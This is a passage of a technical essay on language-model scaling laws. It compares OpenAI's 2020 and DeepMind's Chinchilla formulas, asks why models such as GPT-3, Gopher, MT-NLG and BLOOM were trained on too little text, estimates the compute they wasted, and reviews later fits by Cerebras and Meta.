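Because DeepMind's formula simply adds its two penalties, it implies that doubling a model's size lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model trains on. OpenAI's 2020 paper had a joint formula without this property:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are constants, and the outer exponent ties the effects of size and text together. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined the two approaches:

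L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is DeepMind's formula. If k is less than 1, a larger model gains more from extra text than a smaller one does, and adding parameters helps more when there is more text.

The Meta team tested the new formula on Farseer and on 134 training runs of its own. The best values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, far from 1. On Meta's runs, DeepMind's formula had an average error of 0.8 percent within the range of the fitted data and 5.2 percent on three much larger runs outside it. The new formula's errors were 0.3 and 0.7 percent. On Farseer's largest runs, the new formula's error was 2.3 percent, only slightly better than the 2.5 percent for DeepMind's.

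This interaction is much weaker in DeepMind's data, where k was about 0.77. The new formula predicted the losses there about as well as the old one, slightly better for runs with more text and slightly worse for larger models. Videau and colleagues suggest that k may vary partly because each group set the learning rate and batch size differently.

The outer exponent k does not change the best split of a fixed amount of compute, because the split that gives the lowest value inside the brackets also gives the lowest loss. The best split therefore has the same algebraic form as before, but fitting the new formula gives different values for α and β, which change the result. With these values, the best model size grows as about C^0.55 on Farseer and C^0.46 on Meta's runs. The best number of tokens per parameter would therefore fall with compute on Farseer and rise on Meta's runs, though both exponents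 are still close to one half.

When extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepMind's formula fitted to the Farseer runs gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula gives 20 to 40. Liu and Gore had found a constant ratio of 21 in largely the same runs. They used an additive formula like DeepMind's, but fixed both exponents at one third and left out the worst-trained models.

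The additive formula is therefore the least secure part of DeepMind's result, and it also errs on runs that are not lopsided. In another test on Farseer, Videau's team fitted each formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the ones that used the most. DeepMind's formula did worst on runs with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the range around DeepMind's rule of thumb, where its average error was 3.5 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the new formula.

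## The large models of 2020 to 2022 and their makers' reasons

The re-analyses leave the best number of tokens per parameter uncertain, but the largest models trained between 2020 and 2022 had fewer than even the lowest estimates, around 4 to 6, so they were undertrained. The sizes and token counts the developers chose, and the reasons they gave, help show whether OpenAI's 2020 law was the cause.

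### What the law gives for the same compute

Most of the sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues and from *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which determined the size of the BLOOM model. PaLM's figures come from DeepMind's post about Chinchilla. Sizes and token counts are in billions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameters under OpenAI's law | Tokens under OpenAI's law |
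|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 310 | 170 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei, 2021) | 207 | 42 | 0.2 | 84 | 100 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs, 2021) | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 320 | 170 |
| Yuan (Inspur, 2021) | 245 | 180 | 0.7 | 270 | 160 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 480 | 200 |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | 137 | 168 or 432 | 1.2 or 3.2 | 170 or 340 | 130 or 170 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 650 | 220 |
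| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 | 768 | 1.4 | 1,400 | 290 |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 176 | 370 | 2.1 | 360 | 180 |

The two lists give different token counts for LaMDA. Hoffmann and colleagues give 168 billion, while Le Scao and colleagues inferred 432 billion from the model's size and reported compute. The figure for BLOOM is what its planned budget allowed.

The last two columns take each model's compute as 6ND, except for Gopher, where they use DeepMind's own figure of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's law gives the best size as 1.3 billion × C_min^0.73 parameters, where C_min is the compute in petaFLOP-days after OpenAI's batch-size correction. For a run at the critical batch size, C_min is half the actual compute. DeepMind appears to have halved the compute too, because doing so reproduces the 4.68 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues quoted for OpenAI's law at 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3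 took about 3,650 petaFLOP-days, so its C_min is about 1,820, which gives 312 billion parameters. GPT-3's full compute would train a model of that size on 168 billion tokens. Treating the full compute as C_min would raise every size in the column by about two thirds.

Eight of the nine models have fewer parameters than the law gives and were trained on more text. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher have a little over half the parameters the law gives. Yuan is close to the law's values. PanGu-α is the exception, with about two and a half times the parameters the law gives and less than half the text.

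A developer who believed the law could still have trained a model below the law's best size. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is efficient because of hardware constraints. By their formula, a model as far below the best size as GPT-3 needs only about 23 percent more compute than a model of the best size to reach the same loss. OpenAI could have accepted the extra compute and still used the law in choosing GPT-3's size.

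The 2020 paper also contradicts itself on the right number of training tokens. For a C_min of one petaFLOP-day, its appendix gives 20 billion, but an equation in the main text gives 40 billion. The larger number looks like a slip, since the paper's formula for model size implies about 22 billion. However, the main-text equation gives about 280 billion tokens and 185 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, and about 330 billion tokens and 290 billion parameters for Gopher's. Both results are very close to the real models, while MT-NLG is about a third larger than the equation would give. GPT-3's paper does not indicate that OpenAI used this equation to choose the model's size, and the match may be a coincidence. But because of it, one cannot say with much confidence that GPT-3 departed from the law as its developers understood it.

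### OpenAI's reasons for GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, has the clearest evidence that the law influenced anyone's decisions. The caption to its chart of training compute says that, based on the analysis in the January paper, "we train much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". All ten of the January paper's authors also co-wrote this one, so they almost certainly knew the analysis and meant what they wrote.

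Their example of typical practice was RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. It took roughly 50 petaFLOP-days to train, about the same as the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. By the 6ND estimate, RoBERTa-Large therefore trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 6,000 per parameter, most of which must have been repeats. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on 111 tokens per parameter.

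The law also influenced the rest of the design. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether loss kept falling as a power law in size. It measured gradient noise during training to help choose the batch size, a method from McCandlish and colleagues' 2018 work. Brown and colleagues cited the January paper in explaining that the exact shape of each network hardly mattered, so they could choose shapes that spread evenly across their chips.

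But all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is not the amount the law gives for any of them. The smallest got 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest 1.7. The 13-billion-parameter model got 23, so OpenAI had trained a model at close to Chinchilla's ratio almost two years before DeepMind published that ratio. Much of the paper is an experiment on model size, so it made sense to keep the amount of text constant. A developer applying the allocation rule would have given the smaller models much less text.

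The constant token count also hid the problem. By DeepMind's formula, limited text raised the loss of all eight models by the same amount, so comparing their final losses shows how much adding parameters helped but not how much adding text would have. Brown and colleagues also checked the loss against compute and found at most a slight departure from the power law after extending it by two orders of magnitude. As in the January paper, a close fit could not reveal a wrong allocation of compute between parameters and text.

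OpenAI had another reason to want a large model. The GPT-3 paper is about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input, without further training. Brown and colleagues argued that this ability might improve strongly with scale because it involves storing many skills in the model's parameters. They pointed out that the largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and that each increase had brought better results. Of the January paper's results, this argument depends only on the finding that loss falls smoothly with scale, not on the exponent of 0.73.

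OpenAI therefore had at least two motives for GPT-3's size. According to the caption, it used the scaling law to balance model size against training text. Its reasons in the introduction for building a very large model would have applied under any rule for dividing compute between the two.

### How BigScience chose 176 billion parameters

BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, documented its choice in far more detail. It had 18 weeks on a French public supercomputer, with 384 Nvidia A100 chips working and 32 in reserve. Le Scao and colleagues assumed that each chip would do 10^14 useful operations per second, which gave a budget of 4,838 petaFLOP-days. They rounded this down to 4,500 to allow for interruptions. The rounded budget was about 23 percent larger than the compute used to train GPT-3.

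They fitted their own scaling law to English-language models they had trained, and found that loss fell as C^−0.046, close to OpenAI's figure. For their budget, the fit recommended a model with 392 billion parameters, trained on 165 billion tokens. OpenAI's law gives about 360 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, so a second group had independently reached almost the same wrong answer.

Le Scao and colleagues then used that answer as a limit, with at most 392 billion parameters and at least 165 billion training tokens. They chose 300 to 400 billion tokens because BLOOM was to learn many languages, and they wanted those with little available text to get enough training data. They noted that this range was at the upper end for models of the planned size. With that many tokens, the budget allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters.

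BigScience chose the exact parameter count for engineering reasons. A theoretical study by another group suggested that a network of this size should have 70 to 80 layers. BigScience timed 20 designs on its hardware and shortlisted three, two with 178 billion parameters and one with 176 billion. It rejected one of the larger designs because its attention components were unusually big. It chose the 176-billion-parameter design over the other because it ran 3 percent faster and, with 70 layers instead of 82, would also respond faster in use.

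In this account, OpenAI's law set only an upper limit on the model's size, and the choice within that limit depended on other developers' practice and the needs of a multilingual model. The limit still mattered, because 176 billion parameters looked cautious under OpenAI's law but would have looked far too many under DeepMind's. Le Scao and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's law would have suggested about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for their compute budget.

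BigScience's researchers doubted that they could have followed DeepMind's advice even if they had known it in time, because they lacked enough good multilingual text. They attributed their own scaling fit to having ignored the learning-rate schedule, a factor that Porian and colleagues later found to matter little. BigScience may also have followed OpenAI in leaving embeddings out of its counts. *BLOOM* (2022), the main paper on the model, acknowledges that BLOOM's large vocabulary gives it more embedding parameters than usual, but adds that the scaling literature discounts embedding operations, citing OpenAI's 2020 study.

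DeepMind's paper appeared while BLOOM was training. BigScience responded by training its large models on 25 billion more tokens of repeated text. That was only about 7 percent more than planned, because the model's size was already fixed and most of the computer time was committed.

### Three hundred billion tokens

For the models between GPT-3 and BLOOM, the evidence of their makers' reasons is mostly in the token counts. Jurassic-1 and Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, and MT-NLG trained on 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the common figure to the 2020 scaling paper and GPT-3's training setup. Their account deserves some weight for Gopher in particular, because Jack Rae, the first author of Gopher's paper, also co-wrote theirs.

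A developer who applied OpenAI's law would have increased the number of training tokens slowly as compute (C) grew, in proportion to C^0.27, while one who copied GPT-3 would have kept it at 300 billion.

Scaling up from GPT-3 at the rate in OpenAI's law would mean training Gopher on about 350 billion tokens. MT-NLG, which used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, would have about 365 billion parameters and train on about 390 billion tokens. Its developers instead used three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and a tenth less text. The parameter count therefore grew slightly faster than compute, which no version of OpenAI's law recommends.

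The difference between 300 and 350 billion tokens is too small to prove anything about Gopher alone. The use of the same round number, 300 billion, by several developers is better evidence, because copying GPT-3 explains it more easily than separate calculations do. Developers who had each worked out an allocation for their own hardware would probably have arrived at different figures, and under the usual reading of the law those figures would have been nearer 170 or 200 billion.

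Copying helped developers test whether a new design or dataset was better, because such a test requires holding other things equal. BigScience said it trained one of its test models, with 1.3 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens to compare it with OpenAI's models of similar size. It also took its training settings for these experiments from GPT-3.

Gopher is also part of a family of models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes six, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Gopher is 39 times the size of the next largest, and no model in the family falls in the range of 40 to 70 billion parameters where DeepMind later placed the best size for Gopher's compute. Comparing these models could not have shown that a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on more text, would do better.

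If the others copied GPT-3, the law may still have influenced them indirectly, because OpenAI had used it to justify GPT-3's balance of model size and training text. They would have copied that balance without the reasoning behind it, which included adding at least some text as compute grew.

Google, one of the best-resourced developers, had stopped treating 300 billion tokens as the standard by early 2022. Its PaLM model used 7.9 times as much compute as GPT-3, with 3.1 times as many parameters and 2.6 times as many tokens, which is close to the equal growth that DeepMind recommended. PaLM was still undertrained because growing both by similar amounts roughly preserved GPT-3's low ratio of tokens to parameters. Google published PaLM within about two weeks of DeepMind's paper, so its team must have settled the token count before the paper came out. The team may have heard of the results earlier,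 as Google and DeepMind had the same parent company.

### The appeal of a large parameter count

Developers may instead have wanted large models for their own sake. They usually described a model by its number of parameters, often in its name, and a record was easy to announce. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote of a "race to train larger and larger models".

Language models were already growing rapidly before OpenAI published its scaling law in January 2020, so the law cannot have started that growth. According to figures Brown and colleagues collected, the largest models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 11 billion in 2019, a factor of 110. By early 2022, the largest was MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, a further increase by a factor of about 48. Growth was therefore no faster after the law than before it.

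PanGu-α is the best example of this explanation. For its compute, the optimal size was about 84 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and about 21 billion under DeepMind's. It had 207 billion, more than GPT-3, though it used only a sixth of GPT-3's compute. A developer following any published scaling law would not have chosen that combination, but one who wanted a Chinese-language model on the scale of GPT-3 might have, particularly if suitable text was scarce.

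Jurassic-1 has 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3, and was trained on the same number of tokens. By OpenAI's formula, 3 billion extra parameters at that size lower the loss by little more than a tenth of a percent, so they were of little use except to claim a larger model. Meta's OPT-175B, also from 2022, has exactly as many parameters as GPT-3 and includes the number in its name, which suggests that Meta built it to be compared with GPT-3.

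MT-NLG may also have been meant to demonstrate its makers' software. The title of its paper includes DeepSpeed and Megatron, which are Microsoft's and Nvidia's software for spreading a model across many chips. A model with 530 billion parameters demonstrates such software better than a smaller one trained for longer, so the companies would have had this incentive regardless of the scaling laws.

These are inferences from numbers and titles, and BLOOM shows why they should be treated with caution. BigScience's records show that the last digit of its 176 billion parameters came from a speed test, although the figure looks like an attempt to edge past GPT-3. The records are less clear about why all three shortlisted designs were so close to GPT-3's size, when the budget and the token range would have allowed anything from 160 to 200 billion parameters.

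Many researchers also believed that size brought new abilities. Le Scao and colleagues wrote that the most interesting capabilities of large models arise mainly from "sheer scale alone", meaning that tests on small models might not reveal them. Anyone who held that view had a scientific reason to prefer the largest model they could train, even if its loss was somewhat higher. The 2020 paper's finding that loss fell steadily as models grew supported this belief. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the field's growing models to that finding more than to the allocation exponent. The finding was correct, and DeepMind's own formula includes it.

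### Text and hardware as limits

Some developers may have trained on little text because they had little. BigScience said this was true in its case, but it was only partly true of OpenAI. OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens in its training mix for GPT-3, 410 billion of them from filtered web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It trained the model for 300 billion tokens, using less than half of those pages but going through Wikipedia and some of the other high-quality sources two or three times. OpenAI could have trained for longer without changing anything else.

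OpenAI could not easily have trained on as much text as DeepMind's law recommends. For GPT-3's compute, 20 tokens per parameter means about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, twice as much text as GPT-3's whole training mix contained. OpenAI had filtered Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, so more raw text existed, but it had found that loosely filtered pages were of lower quality.

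BigScience's tests suggest that this concern was reasonable. The group trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of OSCAR, another collection filtered from Common Crawl, and the model averaged 47.1 percent on 27 tasks. An OpenAI model that outsiders believed to have 6.7 billion parameters scored 49.3 percent. Le Scao and colleagues attributed the difference to the poor quality of OSCAR's English text. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good.

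A shortage of text is not a plausible explanation for why Gopher trained on only 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper lists how many times Chinchilla went through each part of MassiveText, and those figures put the whole collection at roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, about eight times what Gopher used. DeepMind already had enough text to train Chinchilla when it decided how to train Gopher.

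Hardware limits, however, were mostly a reason to build smaller models. The more parameters a model has, the more chips it takes to hold them, and the harder it is to keep all those chips busy. BigScience chose among its designs largely on that basis. Such limits help explain why GPT-3 and Gopher had fewer parameters than OpenAI's law gives for their compute, but not why they had more than DeepMind's law gives, because a smaller model would have been easier to train on the same machines.

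### What developers would have done without the law

The practice OpenAI said it was departing from is the best clue to what developers would otherwise have done. If Brown and colleagues had followed typical 2019 practice, they would have trained a smaller model on more tokens, and developers who copied GPT-3 would have done the same.

That recipe might not have been better. At 50 petaFLOP-days, the compute used for RoBERTa-Large, DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 6 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. OpenAI's law gives about 14 billion parameters and 53 billion tokens. RoBERTa-Large had 355 million parameters, much further from DeepMind's figure than OpenAI's was. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, while the scaling laws are for models that predict the next one. At that scale, the 2020 law correctly favored larger models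 and less repetition of text, but it was wrong to continue in the same direction at GPT-3's scale and beyond.

Developers' habits also varied in 2019, and they were already competing to build bigger models. Without its scaling law, OpenAI might still have trained a model of 100 billion parameters or more to study in-context learning, and its limited supply of good text would still have kept the ratio of tokens to parameters low. Even if it had used all 500 billion of its tokens, a 175-billion-parameter model would have had fewer than three per parameter. To reach 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI would have had to decide that a much smaller model was a better use of its chips, and the only detailed study of the question in 2020 supported the opposite conclusion.

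The law's influence is therefore best documented at OpenAI, which used it to justify training GPT-3 on relatively little text, and at BigScience, where it made 176 billion parameters seem a modest size. The developers of Jurassic-1, Gopher and MT-NLG may have been imitating GPT-3 or pursuing size for its own sake, which would explain their choices at least as well as the law does. But they also had no published reason to question GPT-3's recipe, and testing it would have meant spending a large share of a training budget on a smaller model that the 2020 law predicted would perform worse.

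## Estimates of the compute lost

DeepMind's loss formula can be used to estimate how much compute GPT-3 and its successors lost by having too many parameters for their training text. The formula gives a model's predicted loss, and then the least compute that could reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. The actual compute divided by that smaller amount is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the developer could have reached the same loss with half the compute.

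### The calculation for GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its penalties for limited size and limited text are

482.01 / (1.75 × 10^11)^0.3478 = 0.0593

2,085.43 / (3 × 10^11)^0.3658 = 0.1321

They add up to 0.1913. The constant E plays no part, because it is the same for both models in the comparison.

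The cheapest model with GPT-3's loss has the same total penalty, divided differently. At the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the penalty for limited size is β/(α + β) of the total, or 51 percent. That is 0.0981, which leaves 0.0933 for limited text. Solving for N and D gives

N = (482.01 / 0.0981)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 41 billion parameters

D = (2,085.43 / 0.0933)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 780 billion tokens

Training this model would take about 1.92 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is 1.64. OpenAI could have reached the same loss with 39 percent less compute.

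The table compares this with DeepMind's original constants, using the unrounded exponents.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's penalty for limited size | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| GPT-3's penalty for limited text | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Parameters of the cheapest equal model | 20 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens of the cheapest equal model | 1.06 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Compute of the cheapest equal model (FLOP) | 1.31 × 10^23 | 1.92 × 10^23 |
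| Compute-equivalent gain | 2.41 | 1.64 |

Both versions require more text than the roughly 500 billion tokens in OpenAI's training mix. But by the corrected formula, a model with 69 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens would also have matched GPT-3, for a gain of 1.51. OpenAI could therefore have had most of the compute saving without collecting more text, provided that the web pages it left unused were as good as the ones it trained on.

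### Why the losses are modest, and why they vary

The same calculation works for the other large models, taking each one's compute as 6ND. BLOOM's figures use its planned 370 billion tokens.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size relative to the best size (corrected) | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2.1 | 3.0 times | 2.21 | 1.52 |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 2.41 | 1.64 |
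| PaLM | 1.4 | 3.5 times | 2.89 | 1.74 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 4.1 times | 3.11 | 2.01 |
| MT-NLG | 0.5 | 6.0 times | 4.87 | 2.95 |

These gains are small for models three to six times too large because, as in the earlier example, the loss is nearly flat around the best size. If s is the model's size divided by the best size for its compute, the formula gives

gain = [(β × s^−α + α × s^β) / (α + β)]^(1/α + 1/β)

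With the corrected constants, a model twice the best size wastes little compute, with a gain of 1.19. Each further doubling wastes more than the last, with a gain of 1.94 at four times the best size and 4.2 at eight times.

The waste grew with model size from GPT-3 to Gopher to MT-NLG because their developers added parameters while keeping the text near 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. By the corrected formula, a developer who split compute well between parameters and text could have made the same improvement in loss with only 1.5 times as much. PaLM is slightly larger than MT-NLG, but its training wasted a smaller share of its compute because Google also increased the text. PaLM's run still wasted the most compute in total, about as much as the other four runs combined. Together the five runs used about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a little over half of that would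 have been enough to reach the same losses.

Nobody has trained the lower-compute equivalents, but comparing Chinchilla with MT-NLG provides one partial check. Chinchilla used about 31 percent less compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' published results, it scored higher on LAMBADA (77.4 percent to 76.6) and on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both models, trailing only on PIQA (81.8 to 82.0). On these tests, a gain in compute efficiency of about 1.5 times was therefore achievable in practice, though the two models also differed in their training text and methods.

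### How far the figures depend on the fit

The corrected constants deserve more weight than the original ones because DeepMind's search stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding also affects the estimates, and using DeepMind's printed exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, raises GPT-3's gain from 2.41 to 2.98.

The true figures could also be lower than the corrected ones. Czech and colleagues fitted much the same data but kept the most lopsided runs, and they estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute was about 125 billion parameters. By that estimate, Gopher would have been 2.2 times too large, and its gain would be about 1.3 instead of 2.

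All of these figures are extrapolations. GPT-3 used about 100 times the compute of DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget, and no model in the fits had much more than 16 billion parameters. The corrected fit also leaves out the five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high. MT-NLG, at 0.5 tokens per parameter, is just above that cutoff. PanGu-α, at 0.2, is below it, so it may have wasted more compute than the corrected formula's gain of 5.5 implies.

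DeepMind also fitted the formula to models that used its own text and tokenizer, and other developers used different ones. These differences can matter more than how compute is split between model size and training data. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss only 0.009 below GPT-3's, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. The gains therefore estimate what a developer could have saved with its text and methods unchanged, and cannot be used to predict how two real models will compare.

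### Published estimates of the change of rule

Two studies have estimated the gain from replacing OpenAI's scaling law with DeepMind's, as part of measuring how quickly training methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took the lowest loss possible under OpenAI's law at each compute budget and calculated how much compute it would take to reach the same loss under DeepMind's. OpenAI's law required from 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to 4 times as much at the scale of PaLM. They stopped at PaLM because they thought the developers of later models such as GPT-4 probably knew about the better law.

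This method compares two loss formulas fitted to different text with different tokenizers, so some of the gap between them may have nothing to do with the split. Ho and colleagues also considered GPT-3 and PaLM, which had 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to what OpenAI's law recommends. With OpenAI's batch-size correction, however, the law recommends about 0.5 and 0.2. The figure of 4 for PaLM is well above the 1.74 that its actual size and token count give with the corrected constants.

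Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, assumed that DeepMind's formula is correct and used it alone to predict the loss a developer would reach by following OpenAI's allocation rule exactly. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, switching rules gives a 3.7-fold gain. The gain is smallest within the range of compute that OpenAI tested and grows from there, roughly tripling with each tenfold rise in compute at very large budgets.

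The 3.7 depends on several choices. The table changes them one at a time, with each row keeping the changes above it.

| Calculation at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|
| As published, with DeepMind's rounded constants | 3.7 |
| DeepMind's unrounded constants | 3.0 |
| Corrected constants | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's law applied to half the compute, for its batch-size correction | 1.5 |

The last change lowers the gain because it makes the recommended model smaller.

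At GPT-3's compute, the published expression gives a gain of about 11. It assumes a model with 513 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens, whereas the real GPT-3 had about a third as many parameters and was trained on about three times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which recipe many developers used, and that their calculation "does not provide causal evidence". It estimates how much compute developers would have lost by following the law. The corrected formula gives a gain of 1.64 for the real GPT-3 and 2.9 for a model trained with the same compute but with 312 billion parameters, the size the law gives after the batch-size correction. OpenAI therefore saved a good deal of compute by building a smaller model than its law recommended.

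Ho's team estimated from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, GPT-3's factor of 1.64 equals about six months of progress and MT-NLG's 2.95 about 13 months. Gundlach's team attributed a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, nearly a hundred times its figure for the change of scaling rule. The 352 figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the change of network was clearly the larger advance.

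The gain from the better split is hard to confirm from the historical record. About 80 percent of the models with known compute in Ho's data used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range the two laws predict that loss falls with compute at similar rates.

### The cost of running an oversized model

The training figures exclude the compute used to run a model after training. Processing or generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so GPT-3 uses about 350 billion operations per token. The 41-billion-parameter model with the same predicted loss would use 82 billion. GPT-3 therefore takes about 4.3 times as much compute to run, although it took only 1.64 times as much to train.

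By the corrected formula, the model that matches Gopher's performance with the least compute has 47 billion parameters, so Gopher uses 5.9 times as much compute per token. The equivalent model for MT-NLG has 51 billion parameters, and the ratio is about 10. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also takes more compute in the same proportion for a given amount of text.

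Training GPT-3 wasted about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Running it would waste as much again after about 460 billion tokens, counting both the text users enter and the text the model produces. Training therefore accounts for most of the waste in a research model that few people use, but running a popular commercial model soon wastes more than training it did.

GPT-3's larger memory requirement adds to the expense. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and the smaller model takes up 82, so GPT-3 needs more chips just to hold its parameters.

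### What the large models taught

Researchers still learned something from some of the lost compute. GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up many tasks from a few examples, and that performance kept improving at a size no one had tried before. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, many people had expected such a large increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns, and the result surprised most of them, including the essay's writer.

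A smaller model trained on more text might also have shown that language models can learn from examples in the prompt. Chinchilla's results suggest that this ability does not require hundreds of billions of parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with no examples and with 64.

| Model | No examples | 64 examples | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 16.6 | 35.5 | 18.9 |
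| Gopher (280 billion) | 10.1 | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 15.3 |

Chinchilla gained as much from few-shot examples as Gopher did, with a quarter of the parameters. This counts against the idea that GPT-3 had to be so large to show few-shot ability, though it is only one test and Chinchilla used nearly twice GPT-3's compute. OpenAI could not have known this in 2020, because no one had yet trained a model like Chinchilla.

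The value of the engineering is harder to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues credited the effort to build very large models with "substantial engineering innovation", but argued that the models underperformed. Developers had to learn to split a model across many chips and keep the chips busy, skills they would eventually have needed under DeepMind's scaling law too. DeepMind estimated that a model of 520 billion parameters, close to the size of Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, becomes the best choice at about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or 40 times what MT-NLG used.

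## Developers' scaling studies and training practice since 2022

After DeepMind's paper, some developers adopted its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and others repeated the experiments with their own text and training methods. The published results are broadly consistent with DeepMind's. Many developers still train their smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because they consider the cost of running a model as well as training it.

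### Cerebras and the Pile

The chip company Cerebras applied DeepMind's rule in *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023), training seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on the Pile, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The runs used from about 1.5 × 10^18 to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The team also tested other ratios and found that roughly 20 was the most efficient on the Pile too.

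Since all seven models have the same ratio, they cannot be used to independently estimate the allocation exponents, but they do show that loss stays predictable when a developer follows the rule. A law fitted to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent.

The team compared its models with the Pythia models, which all trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile. Two of the models used almost the same training compute:

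| | Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 133 billion | 300 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 107 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10^21 | 6.1 × 10^21 |
| Loss on the Pile's test text | 1.704 | 1.720 |
| Average accuracy on seven tasks | 51.2% | 51.3% |

The larger model has a slightly lower loss, as DeepMind's rule predicts. But the smaller one performs just as well on the tasks and takes less than half as much compute to run. The gap in loss is weak evidence about the best ratio, because the two families used different training settings and the Cerebras models varied substantially around their own scaling law.

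### Meta's fit for Llama 3

Meta fitted its own scaling law before training the largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Like DeepMind, it used IsoFLOP curves to find the best model size at each budget. The training text was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual. The best token count grew with compute, C, as C^0.53, which implies that the best model size grew as C^0.47.

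Meta planned to use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was 3,800 times the largest budget in its study. DeepMind had extrapolated by a factor of only about 190. Meta's extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. It then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter.

The constants Meta printed give a different result. With them, the formula is D = 0.29 × C^0.53, which gives 10.5 trillion tokens and about 605 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter. An exponent of 0.538 would give Meta's figure, so when extrapolating this far, adding 0.008 to the exponent raises the best token count by more than half. Czech and colleagues estimate that Meta's parabolas overstated the best token count by about 60 percent, which would also put it near 10 trillion. It is therefore unclear from the study whether the best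 ratio at this scale is closer to 20 or to 40.

Choosing wrongly between them would waste only about 6 percent of the compute. Meta noticed that its IsoFLOP curves became flatter as budgets grew and concluded that the exact model size did not matter much. By DeepMind's formula, however, a wrong model size wastes the same percentage of compute at any budget. It changes the loss less at large budgets because the penalties for limited model size and limited data are both small there.

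### Other fits

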